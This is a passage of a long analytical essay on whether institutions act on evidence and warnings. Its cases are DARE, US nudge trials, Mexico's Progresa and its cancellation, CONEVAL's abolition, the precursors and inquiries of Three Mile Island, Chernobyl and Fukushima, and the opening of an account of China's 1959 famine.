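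DARE claimed to reach 26 million American pupils in 2007 and now reaches about 1.2 million. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain so large a fall. The letters now stand for Define, Assess, Respond and Evaluate, and the course concentrates on making decisions (Franchi (2026), in *D.A.R.E. evolves its drug prevention curriculum to address new youth challenges*). Hansen, who evaluated the course for DARE, has since cast doubt on that emphasis. In a small, non-randomised study of a different programme, Hansen and McNeal (2025), in *Skill vs. Disposition*, concluded that teaching skills is less likely to prevent drug use than strengthening children's commitment to avoid drugs and correcting their belief that everyone else takes them.

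### How often governments act on evidence

DARE may have been unusually hard to correct because it had a famous name and a national organisation to defend it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied decisions with much less at stake. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with a "nudge unit", a team that tests whether small changes, such as rewording a letter, get more people to respond. Although the cities had the results of their own trials, they adopted the tested change in 27 per cent of cases.

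The trial results made surprisingly little difference to which changes cities adopted. Collins notes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30 per cent of the changes that had clearly worked and 25 per cent of those that had done worse than the existing version. They adopted 38 per cent of the changes in the top third by effect size and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials that gap could be chance.

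The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter. If a trial rewords the annual tax notice, the new wording can simply stay in the template next year. If it tests a new postcard, someone has to decide to keep sending postcards. Money doesn't explain the difference, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for emails, which cost nothing extra to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia. Researchers and officials asked to predict the findings expected evidence to matter more than it did. Inertia also helps to explain why schools kept DARE. By the 1990s it had trained officers and a regular place in the school week, so keeping it required no decision. Popular support can't fully explain why programmes survive or end, because governments also scrap programmes with good results, as Mexico did with its cash payments to poor families.

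An experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities had a more hopeful result. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs after learning them. The researchers also invited some mayors to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which earlier research had found to be cheap and effective. Fifteen to 24 months later, those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters, an increase of about a third.

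Correction probably failed at a different step in Brazil than in the American cases. The mayors had not known about the letters, and once they did, acting was easy and offended nobody. American school officials already knew about DARE, and the cities had run the trials themselves, so more information would have made little difference to either.

### When results do not transfer

Slow adoption is not always a failure, because a policy that worked in one place may do nothing in another. If anything, the Brazilian mayors were too ready to assume that results would carry over. They valued large studies over small ones but gave studies from rich and poor countries equal weight.

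Brazil's health ministry adapted Unplugged, a school drug education programme that had good results in Europe, and introduced it as national policy without waiting for a local trial. Sanchez, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto2.0*, report that its effects in Brazil contradicted the European ones. One later analysis, which Hansen and McNeal summarise, linked the Brazilian version to an increase in the use of several drugs together. Waiting for a local trial would have spared some pupils the programme. Brazil then revised it to restore parts of the original lost in the adaptation, and researchers set up a new randomised trial of the revised version.

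This defence does little for DARE. Doubts about whether results from one place apply in another are a reason to test a programme locally before expanding it, but American schools expanded DARE before testing it. The later results were also consistent across states. Pupils in Kentucky, Colorado and Illinois took much the same course, and it did not reduce their drug use in any of the three.

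## Mexico's cash payments to poor families, 1997 to 2025

In 1997 Mexico's government launched Progresa, a programme that paid poor mothers if their children went to school and the family visited a clinic. Unlike the American schools that adopted DARE, the government set up a large randomised trial before the programme had reached most of the country, and the results were good. The payments continued for 21 years under four presidents, while the programme was renamed Oportunidades and then Prospera. In 2019 a fifth president abolished the payments, and in 2025 his party closed the agency that evaluated social policy.

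### From cheap tortillas to cash

For years the government had tried to help the poor by making food cheaper. Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, reports that the poorest fifth of Mexicans received only 17.3 per cent of a tortilla subsidy supposedly aimed at the poor and 8.5 per cent of a similar milk subsidy, less than an equal share of either. This was mainly because both subsidies operated in cities, while the worst poverty was in the countryside. Another programme, Pronasol, gave money to communities that asked for it, which left room for local politicians to influence where it went.

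Santiago Levy, an economist in the finance ministry, persuaded President Ernesto Zedillo to give cash directly to the poorest families instead. Skoufias (2005), in *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico*, describes the rules. Officials used census data to find the poorest villages, then surveyed every household there and enrolled the poor ones. Mothers collected the money every two months. In late 1999 a family received 80 pesos a month for a child in third grade, 265 for a boy in ninth grade and 305 for a girl in the same grade. The grants rose with age because older children could earn more by working, and secondary-school girls received more because they tended to leave school earlier. Schools had to confirm that each child attended at least 85 per cent of the time. Families received a further 125 pesos a month for food if they made clinic visits. The average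 family's payments equalled about a fifth of its previous monthly spending.

### The trial in 506 villages

The government could not reach every poor village at once, so some had to wait. The programme's managers chose 506 villages in seven states and randomly assigned 320 to start in 1998 and 186 to wait until about the end of 1999. Campbell had recommended using waiting lists in this way. Interviewers surveyed 24,000 households before the payments began and went back repeatedly over the next two years.

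José Gómez de León, the programme's first director, wanted outside evaluators because he expected political attacks and thought only independent results could counter them. He hired the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in Washington. Skoufias, who led IFPRI's team, adds that Zedillo's government was unusually willing to pay for a neutral evaluation because the opposition was gaining support before the 2000 election.

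The payments had little effect on primary school enrolment, which was already 93 per cent. They had a substantial effect after sixth grade, when many rural children left school. The economist Paul Schultz estimated that the programme raised the share who went on to middle school by 5 to 6 percentage points for boys and 7 to 9 points for girls, as summarised in *Rolling Back Progresa* (Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl, 2025). IFPRI also found that children aged one to five were ill 12 per cent less often and that toddlers grew about a centimetre more per year. The typical family in the programme spent 13 per cent more on food than the typical family in the waiting villages, mostly on fruit, vegetables and meat.

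Children in the programme did no better on achievement tests, perhaps because the schools were of poor quality. The trial also could not show whether the conditions attached to the money mattered, since every village that received the money was subject to them. Skoufias listed this as an open question, because unconditional cash might have worked just as well.

Researchers have since found lasting effects on schooling. Araujo and Macours (2021), in *Education, Income and Mobility*, returned to the original sample after 20 years and found 0.3 to 0.4 extra years of schooling among those born as the programme began. They compared villages that joined early with villages that joined 18 months later, so their estimate probably understates the full effect. Parker and Vogl, in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?*, used the programme's uneven spread across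 the country. They estimated about 1.4 extra grades for women who grew up with it and 1.0 for men, though the men's gains were harder to separate from poor areas catching up for other reasons.

### Surviving a change of party

Vicente Fox's victory in 2000 ended more than 70 years of rule by the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). Mexican anti-poverty programmes usually ended with the presidency that created them, even when the next president came from the same party, as Pronasol did in 1994. Fox's minister for social development, Josefina Vázquez Mota, was sceptical of Progresa and was rumoured to be planning to replace it with something based on charity. Lustig, who had helped to arrange the evaluation while at the Inter-American Development Bank, met the minister. Lustig and other analysts also wrote newspaper columns citing the results. Fox kept the programme, renamed it Oportunidades,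 extended it to towns and cities, and expanded it from 2.3 million households to 4.2 million.

Most of the people who credit the evaluation with the program's survival worked on it, including Lustig, Skoufias and Behrman, who was a consultant on the project and later wrote IFPRI's own study of its influence. Another possible explanation is electoral. Borges (2025), in *Populism Trumps Ideology*, reports robust evidence that the payments won votes for whichever party was in office, so any president had a reason to keep handing out money. But Fox could have won those votes with a new scheme of his own, as his predecessors had tried to do. Instead he kept the old rules, and his main change to the school grants was to extend them to high school, because the evaluators had found little effect in primary school and more among older children. This makes the evaluators' account credible despite their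 involvement.

The published results also helped the idea to spread. Three countries had such payments in 1997, and 28 had them by 2008. Parker and Todd (2017), in *Conditional Cash Transfers*, put the number at more than sixty and say that Mexico became the model for many of them largely because of its trial. They also say, in a passage quoted by the Maryland Population Research Center, that much of the evidence still came from the first few years in the original villages. By then the programme covered about a quarter of Mexican households, and the trial no longer had a comparison group because the waiting villages had joined long before. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether results from 1999 still held.

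### The end of Prospera

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing politician who became president in December 2018, objected to the programme on different grounds. After narrowly losing the 2006 presidential election, which he never conceded, he accused the government of using the programme's lists to buy votes. As president, he said that its rolls were inflated by half and that officials stole much of the money, giving families 250 pesos when they were due 1,000. He promised to send a report to the prosecutors. According to Borges, he never sent one and offered no evidence for any of these charges.

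He also argued that Mexico's persistent poverty proved the programme had failed, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Parker on Mexico's redirection of Conditional Cash Transfer program*. The national poverty rate was a poor test of the programme, because it depends mostly on wages and the programme cost only 0.35 per cent of national income in 2008. Poverty could stay high even if the payments made poor families better off than they would otherwise have been, which is why the original evaluators had compared villages with and without them.

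López Obrador at first denied planning the change, but the government announced it in its official gazette on 25 February 2019. The *Decreto por el que se crea la Coordinación Nacional de Becas* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2019) created the body that would run the replacement, the Benito Juárez scholarships, only on 31 May. Meanwhile, many families received nothing for months.

| | Prospera | Benito Juárez scholarships |
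|---|---|---|
| Children up to ninth grade | A grant for each child, larger in higher grades | 800 pesos a month per family, however many children |
| High school students | Paid to the mother, with more for girls | 800 pesos a month, paid to the student |
| Conditions | 85 per cent attendance and clinic visits | Enrolment, with no check on attendance |
| Food and health | Food money, check-ups and health talks | None |
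| Poorest tenth of households receiving it | 52 per cent (2018) | Under a third (2022) |

IMCO (2019), a Mexican think tank, warned in June that the redesign had removed the features behind the programme's gains in food and health. Máximo Jaramillo-Molina, who had criticised Prospera for years, complained in Letras Libres (2022) that it had become a mere scholarship scheme. Borges reports his view that the government could have kept the programme, knowing its faults, or corrected them, but did neither.

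There was more evidence about the programme in 2019 than in 2000, and it was far better known, but the new president treated the evidence differently. Vázquez Mota was sceptical, but she and Fox accepted that the evaluations could settle the matter. López Obrador had believed for twelve years that he lost the presidency because of the programme, and he judged it by accusations that he did not have checked. A trial can protect a policy only while the people in power accept the result, and no rule in Mexico required them to.

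### What happened in the schools

No one ran a trial of the cancellation, but researchers could compare places that had depended heavily on Prospera with places that had depended on it far less. Marquez-Padilla and colleagues combined a large government labour survey with records of payment recipients obtained through repeated freedom-of-information requests. They examined whether enrolment changed more after 2018 where many households had belonged to Prospera than where few had.

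Among boys aged 15 to 17, enrolment fell by 12 percentage points more in places where everyone had received the payments than in places where no one had. Average enrolment for boys that age was 73 per cent. Their employment rose by 8 points, most often in construction. Young men in construction earn as much as high school graduates for years, and graduates earn clearly more only from their early forties, so leaving school could look sensible at 16 and still lower a boy's earnings later in life. For girls of that age, the estimated drop was 5 points, which could be due to chance, and the results for younger children changed with the method.

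Places that relied on Prospera were poorer and might have followed a different trend anyway. But the researchers found no sign of that in the four years before the election, and the fall for older boys was 10 points or more with every alternative method they tried. Parker had studied the programme since the 1990s, including with its first director, so she came to the study with a view of it. A more serious limit is that nobody can use the same method to find out whether the boys went back to school, because the pandemic closed schools in March 2020 and the survey's public files later stopped identifying localities.

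The finding that boys left school after the payments stopped also casts doubt on López Obrador's claim that officials were stealing three-quarters of the money. If they had been, stopping the payments should have made little difference to the families.

The scholarships cost about as much as Prospera had, but benefits fell by 65 per cent in the poorest quarter of localities and more than doubled in the best-off tenth, which includes the big cities and most of the population.

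### The case for universal payments

The government wanted to treat state help as a right, not a reward for good behaviour. Arturo García, a 73-year-old retired taxi driver, told ABC 17 News about the universal pension, which López Obrador had expanded: "You have money or you don't have money, they give it to you." He thought the government was trying to make everyone equal. A universal payment also avoids the mistakes inspectors make when deciding who is poor. After two decades of refinement, Prospera still missed nearly half of the poorest tenth of households.

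The conditions also caused problems, and the trial had never shown that they were necessary. For *The impact of self-reinforcing and self-undermining policy feedback on Mexican social policy*, Ramírez and Velázquez Leyer (2023) interviewed 20 women in the state of Puebla who had received the payments. The women missed the money, but they also described long waits at the clinic, lost wages, and mediators who collected small sums from everyone. One said that doctors made the women bring dogs to be vaccinated, borrowing a neighbour's if necessary, and marked them absent if they didn't. At one clinic, the doctor they wanted to complain about was in charge of the complaints box. Twenty women from one place cannot represent seven million families, though earlier studies had reported similar treatment.

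These interviews help explain why the programme's end met almost no resistance. Many of the women saw the payments as a gift that the government was free to withdraw. The evaluators had measured heights, illnesses and enrolment thoroughly, but a woman who feels humiliated at a clinic may still bring her children there, so those figures would not show her resentment.

Universal payments spread the same budget over more people. Only 34 per cent of Mexico's upper secondary students come from the poorer half of the population, so a grant for all of them goes mostly to the better off. The government could have dropped Prospera's conditions and still targeted the poorest, or tested unconditional scholarships in some districts first and compared the results. The design it chose closely resembled a Mexico City scheme that, according to a 2020 study, had not improved schooling.

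Poverty has nevertheless fallen, from 41.9 per cent of Mexicans in 2018 to 36.3 per cent in 2022 and 29.6 per cent in 2024 (González and González 2025, *Considerable reduction in multidimensional poverty in 2024*). González and González attribute the latest drop chiefly to higher earnings from work. The scholarships therefore deserve little of the credit, and for the same reason Prospera deserved little of the blame when poverty stayed high.

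Voters did not reverse the switch to scholarships. López Obrador's chosen successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, won the 2024 election easily after a large increase in social spending. More households gained from the switch than lost, and those that gained lived mainly in cities, where parents had no reason to notice that boys in distant villages were leaving school.

### CONEVAL

López Obrador also quarrelled with the official evaluators. The National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL), a public body that measured poverty and assessed social programmes for about two decades, openly criticised other public bodies. In July 2016 the national statistics institute, INEGI, changed how it measured household income, and the income of poor Mexicans appeared to jump by a third. CONEVAL called the changes "irregular" the same day, as El Universal (2016) reported. When CONEVAL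 found in 2021 that poverty had risen during López Obrador's first two years, which included the pandemic, he replied that he had "other data".

Congress voted in November 2024, early in Sheinbaum's term, to abolish CONEVAL and several other autonomous agencies. The following June the lower house voted 353 to 126 to transfer CONEVAL's work to INEGI. Supporters said the law would protect INEGI's autonomy and the technical quality of the work (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). Lorena Piñón, a PRI deputy, objected that counting a population and measuring poverty are different sciences (Rojas, *Diputados aprueban la extinción del Coneval*, 2025). INEGI took over on 17 July 2025 and promised independence, transparency and replicable results (LatinNews, *In brief*, 2025).

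INEGI's first poverty report, a few weeks later, gave some support to that promise. The Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia (2025), a group of Mexican think tanks, universities and civil organisations, praised INEGI's professionalism and its decision to preserve CONEVAL's archive. By contrast, Prospera's websites, including the one for researchers, had vanished in 2019. The consortium also warned that some of the new figures, such as those on access to health care and water, might not be comparable with earlier ones.

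CONEVAL both measured poverty and evaluated programmes, and the measurement was easier to hand to a statistics office. A national poverty rate cannot show whether a particular scholarship keeps a boy in school. Lara Caballero's *La implementación de la evaluación en México* (2026) argues that programme evaluation had already gradually come under the finance ministry's control and become a way of justifying decisions, and treats CONEVAL's closure as a turning point. When INEGI published a doubtful figure in 2016, another public agency with its own experts challenged it within hours. INEGI now produces both the income survey and the poverty measure based on it, and the doubts about its 2025 figures came from outside the government.

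## Two reactor accidents: Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A school can teach a useless drug course for years without anyone noticing, but a fault in a nuclear reactor usually sets off an alarm and has to be reported. The nuclear industry ought therefore to find it easier to learn from small mistakes. Safety engineers use the word precursor for a smaller failure that shows the same fault as a later disaster. The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 both had precursors. In both countries engineers had described the danger in writing more than a year beforehand, but neither industry acted in time. The two countries differed much more in what they did afterwards.

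### The stuck valve

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it needs a steady flow of water. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, lost part of its normal water supply and shut down automatically. The pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

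A light on the control panel showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They also relied on a gauge that measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps the cooling water under pressure. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the reading rose while the reactor was emptying. Afraid of overfilling the system, the operators cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the fuel then overheated and broke apart.

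Two weeks later President Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it thought "operator error" explained very little. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, the written procedures were confusing, and nobody had trained the operators for a small leak. Regulators had concentrated on the risk of a large pipe suddenly breaking and assumed that a plant that could survive this could survive any smaller break.

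### Warnings at Babcock & Wilcox

In September 1977 the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the gauge rose, and the operators cut the emergency cooling. They were lucky because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

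Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An NRC official had made a similar point in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, independently worked out how the water level could rise while the pressure fell, and sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about the problem.

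Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident. One had stuck open at Three Mile Island a year earlier, and the plant's managers had responded by installing the misleading light.

Several people had therefore noticed the fault, and their reports had reached people who could act, but nobody was responsible for making sure that warnings were answered. The Kemeny Commission complained that the industry often raised safety questions and partly studied them without settling them. The NRC collected huge numbers of incident reports but had no system for finding patterns in them. The training department at Three Mile Island held one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere.

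These warnings circulated inside a company and a government agency, so the freedom of the American press did not help publicize them. There was public criticism of reactor safety. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a historical article, describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969, argued that emergency cooling procedures left so little room for error that a minor failure could become a disaster. But the group did not have the memo. The NRC was also reluctant to debate safety. It had inherited staff and habits from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. Kemeny's commission found that officials had neglected emergency planning partly because they did not want to alarm the public.

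### How control rods could raise the power

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, and dropping all the rods into the core should stop the reaction. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, dropping the rods could speed up the reaction for a few seconds.

Part of the reason was the effect of steam. In most Western reactors, water cools the fuel and also slows the neutrons, so that they split atoms efficiently. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, so the power rises and boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, because they call steam bubbles voids.

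The rods themselves made things worse. Below the absorbing part of most rods hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. If many rods were in that position, pressing the emergency button had these effects:

1. The rods started down together at about 0.4 metres a second.
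2. At the bottom of the core, the graphite pushed out the water that had been absorbing neutrons. This took about three seconds, and the reaction there sped up.
3. At the top, the absorbing parts entered the core and slowed the reaction. But the core was so big that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors, so this did little to restrain the bottom.
4. The extra power at the bottom boiled more water, and the steam raised the power further. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

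The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. According to Soviet calculations reprinted in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the emergency shutdown button worked well when the core held the equivalent of about 30 rods. With 15, the minimum the rules allowed, it worked only weakly for the first six seconds. With seven, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

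On the night of 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed to a stop. The electricity grid's controllers had asked them to delay the test, and during the long wait at half power the reactor built up xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons. Then the power dropped unexpectedly to almost nothing, and the staff pulled out more control rods to raise it, leaving the equivalent of about eight in the core. They reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, but went ahead with the test. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later alarms registered a runaway rise in power, and six seconds after that came the first sign that the reactor had ruptured.

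The IAEA's advisers say the rods were probably decisive, though they do not claim to be certain what started the surge. The operators had broken the 15-rod rule, but they thought it was meant to keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency button depended on it. The computer that calculated the rod figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

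### Leningrad, Ignalina and the KGB

The first serious warning came from the Leningrad plant, where the Soviet Union had built its first RBMK. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the night of 30 November 1975, mostly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the emergency system shut the reactor down. When the shift restarted it, a fuel channel burst and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. In May 1976, however, a commission of the ministry responsible for the design privately discussed the need for a faster shutdown system to counter the steam effect, but nobody installed one until after Chernobyl.

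Yusov and colleagues also found that managers at Soviet plants routinely put the electricity plan ahead of the safety rules. A Chernobyl engineer was training at Leningrad when the accident happened there, but he did not see it, and Chernobyl's operators never received a proper explanation of its causes. In 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's own Unit 1, which exposed weaknesses in the same design but led to few changes. The plant's present-day account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, lists the Leningrad and Unit 1 failures among those that the authorities concealed.

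In late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect directly in a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, during its startup, and in Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. That December the Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific supervisor, warned in a letter that the emergency system could add to the reaction, and proposed redesigning the rods. In February 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods. This limit was never added to the operating instructions. It might not have been enough, since it would still have allowed a core with the equivalent of only three to five rods in it. A later Soviet inquiry thought the full set of proposals might have prevented the accident.

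The KGB had also reported on the reactors. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983), a note signed by a Moscow KGB officer on 20 May 1983, about six months before the Ignalina measurements, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country. It does not mention the rods. Samoilov worried that a main cooling pipe might burst at a plant with no emergency flooding system and no protective shell round the reactor. The Chernobyl reactors he listed as lacking these protections were Units 1 and 2, not Unit 4, which exploded three years later. The note is good evidence that a closed state could collect unwelcome facts about its own industry, but not that anyone in the KGB foresaw the accident.

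The designers had known about the rods for more than two years and about the steam effect for about ten, so ignorance alone can't explain the delay. They may not have grasped how bad the combination could be. The Soviet inquiry found that they had never calculated the consequences, and the IAEA reports a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Outsiders couldn't correct that belief, because little about the reactor had been published. Until 1984, the Soviet nuclear safety inspectorate had belonged to the ministry responsible for the design. Less than six weeks after the explosion, officials announced a list of repairs, several of which engineers had proposed years earlier, when nobody had the power to insist on them.

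The Soviet nuclear industry had also refused to learn from the accident at Three Mile Island. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, its leaders announced afterward that such an accident was impossible under socialism.

### The American response

The twelve members of the Kemeny Commission included the governor of Arizona, a union president, a professor of nuclear engineering and a woman who lived in Middletown. They took sworn evidence in public, collected more than 150 formal depositions and published their report at the end of October 1979, seven months after the Three Mile Island accident. They criticised the plant's owners, the manufacturer and the federal government that had appointed them. They also noted that earlier studies had repeatedly criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with little effect, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator.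 Carter and Congress kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more authority.

The electricity companies moved quickly because they expected another accident to ruin them all. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta to inspect every plant and spread the lessons of each mishap. INPO shows each plant's grades to the other companies' chief executives but not to the public, and insurers take the grades into account when they set premiums. This secrecy encourages frank answers, but private criticism has limits. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's managers made the needed changes only after the NRC publicly shut it down in 1987, having found operators asleep on duty.

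The NRC created an office to look for patterns in incident reports. From 1984 it required companies to telephone it promptly about serious events and to follow up, normally within 30 days, with a written report explaining the cause. Anyone could read these reports. Under the new rules, an incident like the one at Davis-Besse would have a reporting deadline and public readers, both of which the 1978 memo had lacked.

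American reactors became safer and more productive after Three Mile Island. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of running, roughly a year's work. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s. The country had a little over 400 reactor-years of commercial operation before the Three Mile Island meltdown and has had more than 4,000 since without another. At the old rate there would have been about ten more meltdowns. One accident is a weak basis for a rate, but even a third of that rate would have meant three. There is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from the reforms and how much from growing experience or better management.

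The reforms after Three Mile Island did not work everywhere. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The NRC had suspected a problem and wanted an earlier inspection, but agreed to let the plant run for several more weeks. Its own inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision, and published the finding.

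Three Mile Island did little physical harm. Kemeny's commission expected 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the area that year. Openness explains little of this difference directly, because the American reactor had a strong containment building and the Soviet one had only partial containment. The two investigations are a better basis for comparing the open and closed systems.

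### The account given in Vienna

A correct explanation of Chernobyl reached the Soviet leadership within two weeks. V. P. Volkov, who ran a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, on 1 May 1986 and to the country's leaders on 9 May. He blamed the control rods and the steam effect, not the operators. A government commission also recognised the design faults that month, but the authorities kept this part of its findings secret. In June Aleksandrov, whose institute had supervised the design and who was therefore not neutral, chaired two meetings that blamed the staff.

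In August Soviet scientists presented a detailed account to the IAEA in Vienna. It disclosed the steam effect but attributed the accident to an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators and left out the fault in the rods. The agency's safety advisers found this account plausible and published it that September in a report known as INSAG-1. The following July a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each.

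Several groups of foreign analysts used the data released in Vienna to try to simulate the power surge at Chernobyl, but steam alone did not make the power rise fast enough. Some of them looked for a missing cause and worked out that inserting the control rods would have added to the reaction, which Soviet experts admitted at a conference in 1987. A fuller Soviet admission came in 1991, when censorship had loosened, from an official inquiry led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg. The IAEA's advisers reprinted the inquiry's findings in INSAG-7, their revised report of November 1992, and withdrew several of their earlier charges against the operators.

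| What INSAG-1 held in 1986 | What INSAG-7 held in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| The operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| A shutdown signal that the operators blocked would have saved the reactor | The rules required them to block it, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
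| The operators left too few rods in the core | True, and far more dangerous than INSAG-1 had realised |

In the revision, the advisers still thought it inexcusable that the operators had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. But they found it just as bad that the designers had known of the rod fault for so long without fixing it.

Meanwhile the Soviet industry had been repairing its reactors even as its officials blamed the staff. It redesigned the control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, added a separate fast shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds, and doubled the minimum number of rods in the core. RBMKs have run since then without a similar accident, so a closed state could fix a technical fault after the fault had destroyed a reactor. Outsiders had trouble checking the work, and INSAG-7 repeatedly notes that its authors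 "had been told" of the repairs. The institutions changed less. In 1991 Shteynberg's inquiry found that the country still had no law on nuclear power and no organisation with full responsibility for the safety of any plant.

### Fukushima

Japan had free elections and a free press when a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The water knocked out the power for the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about six metres.

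In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers, working from a government panel's study of earthquake risks, calculated that a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 metres. Managers ordered more research instead of building defences, and the company gave the regulator the figure only four days before the 2011 disaster. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told one of the regulator's expert panels that an enormous tsunami had swept the same coast in the year 869. The company's representative played it down and the regulator let the matter drop, so a warning given openly to the right officials had no effect.

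The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials often moved on to jobs in the industry. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima, reported that TEPCO had concealed damage. The regulator gave his name to the company and left it to investigate itself.

Defenders of Popper could fairly call this a closed institution inside an open society, because the evidence for that label came before the disaster. If they applied it only afterward, any failure would count as proof of secrecy. Anyone could see in 2000 that the regulator answered to a ministry with an interest in nuclear power, and the scandal over TEPCO's false records became public in 2002. Japanese voters could change the government, but one party ruled almost without interruption from 1955 to 2009, so officials had little reason to fear being replaced. Fukushima is strong evidence against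 the idea that a free press and elections are enough to keep a technical agency honest.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan responded much more like the United States in 1979 than the Soviet Union in 1986. Parliament appointed an independent commission, which questioned the former prime minister and TEPCO's executives in public. In 2012 the commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. That year parliament abolished the regulator and replaced it with one outside the industry ministry. Every reactor had to meet new safety rules before it could restart, and many never have.

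## Famine in China, 1959 to 1961, and famine prevention in India

In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state collected grain based on those reports. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. India was about as poor, but it has had no major famine since independence in 1947. The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave much of the credit to its elections and newspapers.

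Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The party merged farms into huge communes, fed peasants in communal kitchens and sent millions of farm workers to make steel and dig reservoirs. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes the famine to this plan, which moved labour out of farming while demanding more grain from the farmers who stayed. The government had also banned private grain stores and food markets and stopped peasants from moving away, so a village that ran short of food depended entirely on the state.

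### One false harvest figure

Xinyang, a prefecture of 8.5 million people in Henan province, had set up the country's first commune, and its leaders felt obliged to show results. In 1959, a drought year, Xinyang's Huaidian commune harvested 5,955 tonnes of grain but reported 23,050. The county set a delivery quota of 6,000 tonnes, slightly more than the whole crop, and officials collected 5,185. That left about 21 kilograms for each of the commune's 36,691 members, little more than a month's food. By June 1960, 12,134 of them had died.

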